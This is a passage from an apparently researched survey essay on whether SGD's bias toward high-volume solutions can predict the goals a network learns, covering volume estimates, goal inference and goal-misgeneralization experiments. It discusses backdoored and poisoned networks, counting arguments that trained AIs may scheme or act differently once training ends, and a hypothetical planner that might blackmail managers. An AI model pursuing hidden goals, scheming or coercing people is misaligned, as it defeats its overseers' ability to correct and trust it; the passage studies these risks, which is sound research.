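2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g, which all start at 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor *f*, which starts at about 2.718.
4. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace *f* with its square root, reset the record of visits and continue.

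Suppose one pair of accuracies has a million times as many settings as another. At first the walk visits the first pair far more often, but each visit raises that pair's estimate and makes the next visit less likely. The visits even out only when its estimate is about a million times the other's, so the ratio of the estimates then matches the ratio of the counts. The estimates become more precise as the factor shrinks. Pakman and colleagues stopped after taking the factor's square root about 17 times.

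To save time, the count included only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. The score for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly. A random draw from these networks would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that score, because the counts fall steeply on either side.

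Pakman and colleagues trained the networks to sort images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, into ten classes. The base network had one convolutional layer. The deeper network had an extra convolutional layer and 76,282 parameters, and the wider network had twice as many units in a later layer and 151,862 parameters. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of new images classified correctly, the first for random sampling and the second for gradient descent on the whole training set.

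| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
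| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then to 13.5. The gap shrinks at every step in every row except the one for the deeper network on MNIST, where it grows from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600, though that network's scores under gradient descent varied by about five points between runs. When gradient descent used small batches instead of the whole training set, it did somewhat worse on MNIST, and the gaps at 600 images ranged from 6.7 to 11.7 points across the six cases.

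Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also found that as the training set grew, the counts clustered more tightly around the peak, meaning the networks that fit the data became more alike in test accuracy.

### Whether more data closes the gap

A gap in percentage points can shrink just because both scores are approaching 100%, but the ratio of error rates shows no consistent decline. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling in the base network makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as SGD (71.5% against 41.3%), and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many (25.0% against 11.5%). On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the same network falls from 1.7 to 1.4. On MNIST, all three networks did worse under random sampling with 600 images than under SGD with 300, so by this measure SGD's bias still improved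 accuracy more than doubling the data did.

The amount of data doesn't explain the whole conflict either. Yang and colleagues' MNIST test used only 250 images, fewer than in two of the three training sets in the table, but random sampling still reached a test accuracy of about 76%, against 68% for SGD. The obvious difference is the network, which had only 362 parameters. Yang and colleagues found that random sampling's advantage shrank as networks became wider and was gone at about a million parameters. Perhaps a tiny network has less room to fit the data badly, in which case the result would be a poor guide to large models.

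The experiment by Mingard and colleagues fits the trend that Pakman and colleagues describe, since random sampling had caught up with SGD by 10,000 images. But it relied on the formula for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences from SGD in 2020, when they approximated random sampling for networks of finite width. It is therefore unclear whether the gap closes completely for ordinary networks.

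Two networks with the same test accuracy may also have learned different things. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. Researchers often study this with modular (clock-like) arithmetic. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had all learned a modular arithmetic task, some found by a sampling method that favours large volumes and others trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After both kinds had memorized some new, noisy data, the high-volume networks still scored about 95% on the original task and the AdamW networks about 75%, a difference that the original test could not have revealed.

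### The volume around one trained network

For larger networks, researchers measure the region around a single trained network rather than surveying all of parameter space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move away from the trained parameters in many random directions, and in each one record the distance *r* at which the network's outputs have changed by a fixed small amount. With *n* parameters, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^n. They also weight the region by the distribution of starting weights, which gives the probability that a freshly initialized network would behave almost exactly like the trained one.

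Scherlis and Belrose estimated this probability at one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. The true figure is probably higher, because a few rare directions account for almost all of the volume and random samples nearly always miss them. If the region extends 1% further in one direction than in another, that direction contributes 1.01^31,000,000 times as much to the average, a number with about 134,000 digits. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by favouring flatter directions, which they identified from the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

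Scherlis and Belrose used the method to compare normal networks with "poisoned" ones, which are trained to fail on held-out examples. In 2020 Huang, Goldstein and colleagues had found that poisoned networks sat in much smaller regions of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose found the same in an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, even when they measured the volume using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, scheming and other hidden behaviour.

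Networks that generalize well can also fill little volume, so a small volume does not by itself indicate bad behaviour. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on a small part of a data set and others on much more of it, then measured all the volumes using only the small part. The networks trained on more data also fitted the small part and generalized far better, but they filled much less volume. They were "sharp minima", where a slight change to the parameters raises the loss quickly. Networks poisoned with wrong labels also filled less volume than normal ones, even when the wrong labels amounted to only about 3% of the original training set.

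Volume shrank whether the extra examples were right or wrong, although wrong ones shrank it more. A small volume seems to indicate that a network has learned something its training data did not require. A model that had picked up a hidden aim might have an unusually small volume, but so might one that had picked up a useful fact.

Fan and colleagues use these measurements to explain why more data improves generalization. With a small data set, solutions that generalize very well already exist, but they are too small for SGD to find. Adding data shrinks nearly every solution, but the large, mediocre ones shrink faster, until the good ones are among the largest left.

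### One solution and all the solutions like it

Fan and colleagues found exceptions in two tasks, modular arithmetic and sorting points on a spiral. The solutions that SGD reached filled less parameter space than solutions from larger data sets that it could have reached but didn't. These exceptions don't necessarily contradict the volume hypothesis, because it concerns total volume rather than the volume of any single solution.

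Suppose one solution generalizes well and fills 1,000 units of volume, while a million separate solutions generalize badly and fill one unit each. The good solution is 1,000 times larger than any other, but a random draw from their combined volume will land in a bad one 99.9% of the time. Measuring the region around each trained network would show that the good solution is larger, but not how many bad solutions there are.

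Reordering the units in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 64 different units has about 10^89 equivalent arrangements. These copies don't affect the comparison between two solutions that each have 64 different units, because both have the same number of them. The comparison depends on how many solutions share the behaviour in question without being reorderings of each other.

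The studies measure volume for different sets of networks. Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume around one network. Mingard and colleagues add up the volume of all networks that give the same labels to 100 images, while Pakman and colleagues include all networks with the same score, regardless of which images they get wrong. To predict whether a trained system will scheme, one would need the total volume of all networks that scheme, for whatever reason. Carlsmith's strict counting argument relies on there being very many such networks, so finding that one schemer fills less volume than one honest model would not refute it.

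Even the right totals would not be enough if SGD favours some regions over others. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences. For two groups of solutions, A and B, that fit the training data,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

Here P is the probability that training ends in a group, and density is P divided by the group's volume. If A has 1,000 times the volume of B, but SGD's endpoints are ten times as dense in B, then training is 100 times as likely to end in A.

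The strongest version of the volume hypothesis sets the density term to zero. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, partly because SGD moves quickly along steep directions and slowly along flat ones, so its endpoints are not spread evenly. They endorse weaker versions, including one in which the volume term is only larger than the density term. They also suggest that Adam often generalizes worse than SGD because it partly undoes the parameter-function map's bias toward simple functions.

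The density term clearly mattered in Peleg and Hein's experiments, since SGD regularly moved from typical solutions to rarer, better ones. Measuring this term directly would require finding the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose propose this measurement as future work, and it would give almost exactly the probability needed for prediction.

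### Limits of scale

Every method becomes impractical at sizes well below those of the models people worry about. Guess and check has been used on at most 32 images in two classes. The longest Wang–Landau run took 645 hours on a workstation with several graphics cards, for 600 images and a network of about 152,000 binary weights. Mingard and colleagues could tell functions apart only by their outputs on 100 images or fewer, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of samples needed. The volume around a single network has been estimated for networks with up to 31 million parameters, while modern generative models have 30 to 30,000 times as many.

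The starting point may be a more serious obstacle than size. These studies all examined random networks or networks trained from random weights. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a pretrained model, and even one as small as Pythia 31M lies in a region that a random draw would essentially never hit. None of these experiments measured the volumes relevant to these later stages, which are those of the different behaviours reachable from the pretrained weights.

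## Whether a bias over functions says anything about goals

The results so far concern functions from inputs to outputs. Even if researchers knew the probability that SGD ends at each function a network can compute, they would need more to forecast a learned goal. They would need a measure of simplicity that applies to goals and a way to infer a system's goals from its behavior. They would also need to know how the system behaves where rival goals lead to different actions, usually in situations that training left out.

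### Short in which language?

The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object in question. A program has to be in some language. Write K_A(x) for the complexity of x in language A and K_B(x) for its complexity in language B. If both languages can express every computation, the invariance theorem guarantees a constant c such that, for every x,

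|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for x in B gives a program for x in A. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most that length. The same argument works after swapping A and B.

An interpreter of ten thousand bits makes no practical difference for a billion bits of data, but goals have much shorter descriptions, so the choice of language can change which goal is simpler. Suppose "go to the parcel" takes 100 bits in language A and "go to the mat" takes 80. In language B, the program 0 means "go to the parcel", and a program starting with 1 means whatever the rest means in A. The parcel then takes 1 bit and the mat takes 81. This reverses the ranking of the two goals, although the theorem still holds with a constant of little more than 100 bits.

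Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the same trick in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and note that the constant between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Nobody would seriously choose B, but what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

Intuition is a poor guide to which functions are simple, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with an example using the numbers from 0 to 18. The function f(x) = x fits their data, in which 4, 8 and 11 map to themselves. So does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 in arithmetic modulo 19, but it gives f(0) = 9. Belonging to a small family doesn't make the first function simpler, because both belong to families of 361. The first is one of the functions of the form ax + b, and the second is one of the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Preferring low powers of x doesn't work as a general rule either, because it fails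 badly on the function that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, which most programmers would call simple. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any probability distribution amounts to a simplicity bias in some language, since the most likely outcomes can always be given the shortest codes.

The claim that SGD prefers simple solutions is meaningful only once a measure of simplicity is specified. For functions, Mingard and colleagues used parameter-space volume, so the network itself serves as the description language. For goals, people mostly rely on the length of a phrase in English. In a May 2026 discussion, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a commenter imagined AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, with its goal set by random bits. He offered odds of 999,999 to 1 against its wanting to build anime cat-girls. The post's author suspected that the question had no answer because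 no encoding of goals as bits is privileged, though some look weirder than others.

A respondent to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought that the human sense of simplicity partly matches a network's real bias. When a model generalizes badly, engineers who get a second try can often guess what the data lacked, add it and see the behaviour improve.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, the length of a description for someone who already has certain information. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who owns a copy. A pretrained language model has something like a copy of most goals that people write about. A short phrase like "do what the user wants" may therefore be enough to describe a goal to it, but so may "get a high score from the grader".

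### One behaviour, many goals

Suppose someone has watched the delivery robot in every possible room, and it always goes to the mat when the parcel and the mat are apart. This doesn't show that the robot wants mats unless the robot is good at getting what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair for which p(R) = π. At least four pairs explain the robot:

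| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 for the mat, 0 for the parcel |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 for the mat, 0 for the parcel |
| Goes to the mat whatever the rewards are | 0 for both |
| Takes the option with the highest reward, but mistakes mats for parcels and parcels for mats | 0 for the mat, 1 for the parcel |

More observation can't distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same behavior in every room. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy.

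A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the silly ones. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so in any ordinary language it is hardly longer. The same change works for every pair, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and consistently acts against what it wants. The third explanation is also close to the shortest possible, because every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and the third adds only an instruction to ignore the reward.

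The explanation we would accept for a human being is probably longer than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences and errors would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the acceptable explanation is longer. Their proofs assume a language in which operations such as changing a sign take short programs, and the result is false in some other languages.

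*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the angels because the predictions are the same. But the choice between sets of preferences that predict the same behavior matters as soon as someone builds an AI to satisfy them. A commenter gave the example of a person who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. An AI might infer that the person wants coffee, or that they would rather do without it and can't. It might also infer that avoiding heroin is a mistake, since people who try heroin go on to behave as if they want it.

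All four explanations of the robot predict the same trips until something changes the planner. If further training and a better camera stop the robot confusing the two objects, the fourth explanation predicts that it will switch to parcels, while the first predicts that it will get better at finding mats. Developers keep making their systems more capable, so they need to know which of the two explanations is correct for their system.

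A similar doubt arises with a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a text map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model might have a slight preference for keys, or it might wrongly expect to need one.

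Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with small classifiers called probes. The probes recovered the rough positions of the model and the goal square, and some of the model's planned moves. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out this kind of progress, because it applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. But the prompt had already named the square that the probes located, and finding a goal that nobody has named is harder.

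An experimenter who can design new environments for an agent can in principle identify its goal if the agent maximizes its reward perfectly, sees everything and generalizes perfectly. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet those conditions. The certainty one needs also depends on the purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants the best policy can use any reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

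Knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to get the best outcomes for patients. Treatment A succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, and the AI has learned exactly how success varies with blood pressure. It then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a good level.

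Two models of cause and effect match everything in the training data. In one, treatment B now succeeds for 80% of patients and A for 20%. In the other, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who knows that the AI is competent and wants patients to do well still can't say which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues derive a test for when an observer can rule out at least one action. Roughly, an action is easier to rule out if the new condition was already common in training.

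### Generalizing well on which rooms?

According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well fill most of the volume. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that, in the standard theory, a model generalizes well if it rarely errs on new examples from the same source as the training data. If one training room in a thousand had the parcel off the mat, a robot that always goes to mats would fail in only 0.1% of rooms. It would be an excellent generalizer by that standard, but it would fail every time in a building where parcels never lie on mats.

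Suppose 90% of the volume that fits the training data belongs to robots that seek mats, 9% to robots that seek parcels and 1% to robots that crash into furniture. The volume hypothesis is true of this robot, but a random draw will still produce a mat-seeker nine times out of ten. Calling the favoured solutions "simple" doesn't help. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the older theory had theorems connecting the simplicity of a class of models with good generalization, while newer explanations apply the word to single models and have no such theorem.

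*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a case closer to current practice. Developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and every label is right. The model may learn to predict whether code is correct or what a human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code that is too subtle for the engineer to judge. The paper proves that training which is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization, but not that this is likely.

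Researchers could ask the volume question about inputs that reveal more about goals than the 100 test images Mingard and colleagues used. If a robot's network were small enough, they could test it on 100 rooms in which the parcel and the mat are apart, and estimate the share of the volume that corresponds to going to each. This would be a forecast about the robot's goal, but only if someone had already thought of the mat as a possible goal.

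### Goals as summaries and goals as causes

Researchers also disagree about what a forecast of an AI's goals would predict. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses the name "goal realism" for the view that an AI's goal is a real part of the AI that explains its behaviour. In the simplest version of this view, the network stores its goal in a separate place, and one could replace the goal without changing the machinery for achieving it.

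Belrose and Pope reject this view in favor of goal reductionism. They hold that a network learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that talk of goals summarizes those habits. They think a separate goal slot would be inefficient, because machinery that could serve any goal has to store information that is useless for the current one. Networks trained as a whole for one task also usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

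Belrose and Pope next grant that a system might contain an explicit objective. In their example, a language model proposes N plans for a hospital operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest score. When N is large enough, they expect it to choose a plan such as one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Someone who describes the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits might instead expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. But the classifier learned simple features of safe plans, and a plan full of cleaning has more of those features than a plan full of blackmail.

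The example does show that a system's internal objective can be a bad guide to what it does. It gives weaker support to their claim that an AI's training data reveal its goals, because the hospital's records contain operations and the planner has stopped performing them. Neither the records nor the phrase "avoid lawsuits" would have led anyone to expect this extreme.

Belrose and Pope also discuss Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly all the small dark dots in the air around its pond are flies, so a frog that aimed at dots would catch just as many. Fodor concluded that natural selection could not have favoured aiming at flies over aiming at dots, and took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Alexander Rosenberg replied that Fodor had wrongly assumed a precise inner goal for selection to pick out. Belrose and Pope agree. They say that evolution and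 SGD only need to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet, which is easier than picking out a precise goal.

The frog poses the same problem as the robot with the parcel and the mat. Rosenberg may be right that there is no fact about what the frog is aiming at while flies and dots coincide. But if somebody throws black pellets over the pond, the frog will either snap at them or not, and reductionism doesn't predict which. Reductionism does turn a question about the frog's mind into one about its behaviour, which is progress because people can test the answer. The likely situations can also change. A respondent to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed to birth rates, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China.

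Belrose and Pope base their positive claim on the view that nearly all AI training is imitation of some distribution of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate its better attempts and avoid its worse ones. If the imitated behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal, a good imitator's behaviour will too. They acknowledge that training data can contain conflicting patterns. They also acknowledge that nobody knows which one a model will follow in unfamiliar situations or how agents will behave over long periods, and these are the cases in which people most want a forecast.

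Their opponents think that this leaves out planning. A person who books a flight to New York usually wants to be in New York and knows that the flight will take them there. Carlsmith argues that an AI that reasons this strategically about explicit goals has goals in more than a deflationary sense. Its behaviour in training would be only one result of its objective, and in a different situation the same objective could lead to behaviour that it had never shown. Another respondent added that people sometimes scheme even when an overseer has selected them for good behaviour, so anyone who rules this out for AI has to explain how AI differs from humans. The same respondent thought that the first AI systems to transform the economy might still lack the kind of hidden goals that scheming requires.

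Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internal states. Suppose a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. It may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and we could describe it as pursuing cheese in all three cases. If the maze has no cheese, random wandering works as well as any other way of getting it, so a behavioural test can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well some formal model fits the system. Still, an experimenter can replace the cheese, or feed the mouse first, and see what it does. The results would be useful even if no single description of the goal were the right one.

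Reductionism and realism lead to different expectations. If a learned goal is a summary of habits, as on the reductionist view, a system in a new situation should act roughly as its training data show for the most similar case, and its habits may conflict from one unfamiliar situation to another. If a capable planner has an objective, as on the realist view, it should pursue that objective even in situations that look nothing alike, using means that nobody demonstrated. It may also behave differently once it concludes that its training is over.

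Belrose and Pope call speculation about hidden motives unfalsifiable. One reply was that this is true only if tools for examining networks never become good enough to find such motives. With good tools, a researcher could alter one internal representation and observe how the network's behaviour changes. The change should redirect behaviour in every situation if the network is a planner of the kind realists describe, but only in some situations if it is a collection of habits.

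### Four grades of prediction

People on both sides say their theories predict goals, but they can mean different things by this, some much harder than others. The easiest is explaining a goal after seeing it, which philosophers of science call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long dispute about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. One reason to distrust accommodation here is that almost any outcome can count as the simplest if the measure of simplicity is left open. If the robot goes to mats, one can say that mats are simpler because they are flat and uniformly red, but if it had gone to parcels, one could have said that parcels are simpler because they are compact.

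It is harder to choose between two named goals in advance. The toy calculation with the robot's two weights did this, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) does it with trained networks. Brown and Young trained agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, then put pairs of objects in new mazes. Their model uses an agent's training history to predict which object it will prefer. The model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by 298 agents, and Brown and Young supplied the list of shapes and colours it could use. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one task, it could also predict the preferences of agents trained on two tasks in a row. Testing this kind of prediction takes many cases, because a coin toss is right half the time. Ten correct choices in a row would happen by luck about once in 1,000 attempts.

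A stronger forecast gives the threshold at which one goal replaces another, as Marty and colleagues did for the colour and shape of digits. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a theory of such thresholds for agents. Regret is the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best possible. The theory measures complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how fast the volume of nearly-as-good parameters shrinks around a solution. In the usual approximation, a Bayesian learner that has seen *n* episodes favours the policy with the lowest value of

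*n* × regret + λ log *n*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crude policy has a regret of 0.01 per episode and a λ of 5, while a perfect policy has no regret and a λ of 25. Using natural logarithms, the Bayesian learner favors the crude policy until about 19,800 episodes and the perfect one after that. SGD is not a Bayesian learner, so this threshold would need testing. As with Marty and colleagues' formula, there is no threshold for switching between the parcel goal and the mat goal, because the two earn the same reward in training.

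The hardest task is to name a goal in advance without a list of candidates. In the robot example, this would mean predicting "mats" from only the architecture, the data and the training procedure. None of the theorems or measurements described so far does this. The robot calculation began with one weight for the parcel and one for the mat, and Marty and colleagues also needed the competing rules beforehand. Researchers might find candidates by examining the features of a partly trained network, and they would then only have to choose among named goals. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that nobody could have foreseen ice cream is about naming a goal without candidates, so it could be correct even if choosing between ice cream and fruit were easy.

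## Experiments on small agents whose learned goal can be checked

Researchers can directly test a claim about the goal of an agent that plays a simple video game. They move an object that was always in the same place during training and watch where the agent goes, over thousands of episodes if necessary. A training run takes between 40 minutes and 40 hours on one graphics card, so they can also change the training and see whether the goal changes.

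### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game built to test how well agents cope with new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original version, in which the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. The character dies if it touches any of the obstacles between them, some of which move. The coin is the only source of reward.

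Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, as parcels and mats had for the delivery robot.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so how often it gets the coin means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. The paper also promotes a proprietary remedy, which raised the rate to 71.70%. Langosco and colleagues scored their agents differently,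 so their rates can't be compared with these. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and another training algorithm, and the agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

"Go right" could mean either moving right or reaching the wall, because every training level ended at a wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Their training method also teaches the network to estimate how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate. The network therefore acted as if its goal were to move right, but anyone who had inferred its goal from the reward estimates would have thought it was to reach the wall and predicted the wrong behaviour.

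Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. It may be easier because its features are simpler or favoured by the network's inductive bias, or because the agent succeeds at it more often. This is plausible, but they did not measure how simple the goals of going right and reaching the coin were for the network before training it. They say that going right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn", but their main evidence is that the agent learned it, so the explanation accommodates the result rather than predicting it.

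People did expect failures of this general kind. Lee Sharkey, one of the team, conceived the CoinRun demonstration, and two of the other experiments used environments that Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had already proposed. In effect, they had informally and correctly predicted which of two named goals an agent would learn, though they didn't derive the prediction from a theory of SGD. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that researchers designed many of the known examples to show the failure, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is.

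In Barnett's environment, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which someone might have guessed. But it also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. Reaching those pictures would be hard to think of when listing candidate goals.

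### How many counterexamples it takes

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, agents learned to find it anywhere in a new level.

As with the network that learned addition, training favored some of the rules that fit over others. The agents learned something that worked for placements they had never seen, although they could have fitted the 2% with a set of exceptions. This is what one would expect from counting the rules that fit and giving simpler ones more weight.

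Sometimes more than 2% of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from a substitute before an agent learns the intended one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their game Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept seeking the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. A version of the keys and chests game also needed about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, where the cheese usually shares a square with a dish, about 1% was enough.

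Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem about this. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most α in average reward, because it is perfect in all the other levels. If training stops once a policy is within α of the best possible score, it may stop at this policy. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and they say that it does not model inductive bias. It applies equally to the corner and the dish, so it can't explain why one needed ten times as many counterexamples as the other. They did not predict the thresholds they measured.

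The proposed remedy doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's goal, or to think of the corner beforehand. During training, an adversary looks for levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, these will be levels with the cheese away from the corner, so it gets more practice on the levels where it goes wrong.

An idealized form of this method provably prevents goal misgeneralization within the available set of levels. In practice, every version tested worked in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of the levels were counterexamples. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of counterexamples tested, but it calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is rarely feasible outside a toy game. In the game with keys and chests, one version that estimated these scores did worse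 than standard training.

The method also needs a way to produce unusual levels and a correct reward in those levels. Engineers could use it on the delivery robot if their simulator sometimes put a parcel on the bare floor, but if every simulated parcel came with a mat, the adversary would find nothing wrong.

### Singular learning theory

Chris Elliott and colleagues offer a theory of why an agent might ignore rare counterexamples at first and account for them after more training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, they extend Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory to reinforcement learning.

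The theory describes a Bayesian learner rather than SGD. This learner gives every parameter setting a weight, which falls as evidence accumulates that the setting performs badly. The simplest statistical models have one best setting, and after enough data nearly all the weight lies close to it. Neural networks have many equally good settings, which can form curves and surfaces that cross each other. The standard formulas for how the weight is distributed then fail. Models like this are called singular.

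Watanabe's theory replaces the cloud with a measurement of volume. Take a solution and consider the nearby settings whose loss is at most *c* above its own. As *c* shrinks towards zero, the volume V of this region shrinks too, roughly according to

V(*c*) ∝ *c*^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, which Lau and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Three small cases show what it measures:

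- With one parameter and a loss of w², the settings within *c* of the best lie between −√*c* and √*c*. Their volume is 2*c*^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.
- With two parameters and a loss of w1² + w2², the region is a disc of area π*c*, so λ is 1.
- With two parameters and a loss of w1², the second parameter has no effect. Within any fixed range of w2, the volume is again proportional to *c*^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.

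In a model with *d* parameters and no such redundancy, λ is *d*/2 for every solution, but in a neural network it can differ between solutions. Solutions that need fewer parameters to have precise values have a lower LLC and are simpler in the theory's sense.

The LLC matters because it determines how much weight the region around a solution retains. For a policy in a game, the loss is the regret, G. After *n* episodes, the Bayesian learner has multiplied the weight of each setting by about e^(−*n* × regret). Around a policy with regret G, the settings that still have much weight compared with the policy itself are those whose regret exceeds G by no more than about 1/*n*. They fill a volume proportional to *n*^(−λ), so the total weight of the region is about e^(−*n*G) × *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives what physicists call the free energy:

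*n*G + λ log *n*

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Scherlis and Belrose observe that this Bayesian view of training resembles the strong volume hypothesis. Unlike in that hypothesis, policies with some regret are also candidates here, and mistakes are penalised more heavily as *n* grows.

### When a simpler policy wins

Suppose a simple policy has a regret that is higher by δG than that of a complex policy, while the complex policy has an LLC that is higher by δλ. The first term of the free energy favours the complex policy by *n* δG, and the second favours the simple one by δλ log *n*. Since *n* eventually outgrows its logarithm, the complex policy wins in the end. The switch comes at the critical number of episodes *n*\*, where the two terms balance:

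*n*\*/log *n*\* = δλ/δG

For example, two average LLCs in the experiment by Elliott and colleagues differ by 202.5. With this difference as δλ and an assumed regret gap of 0.05, the ratio is 4,050 and *n*\* is about 43,000 episodes.

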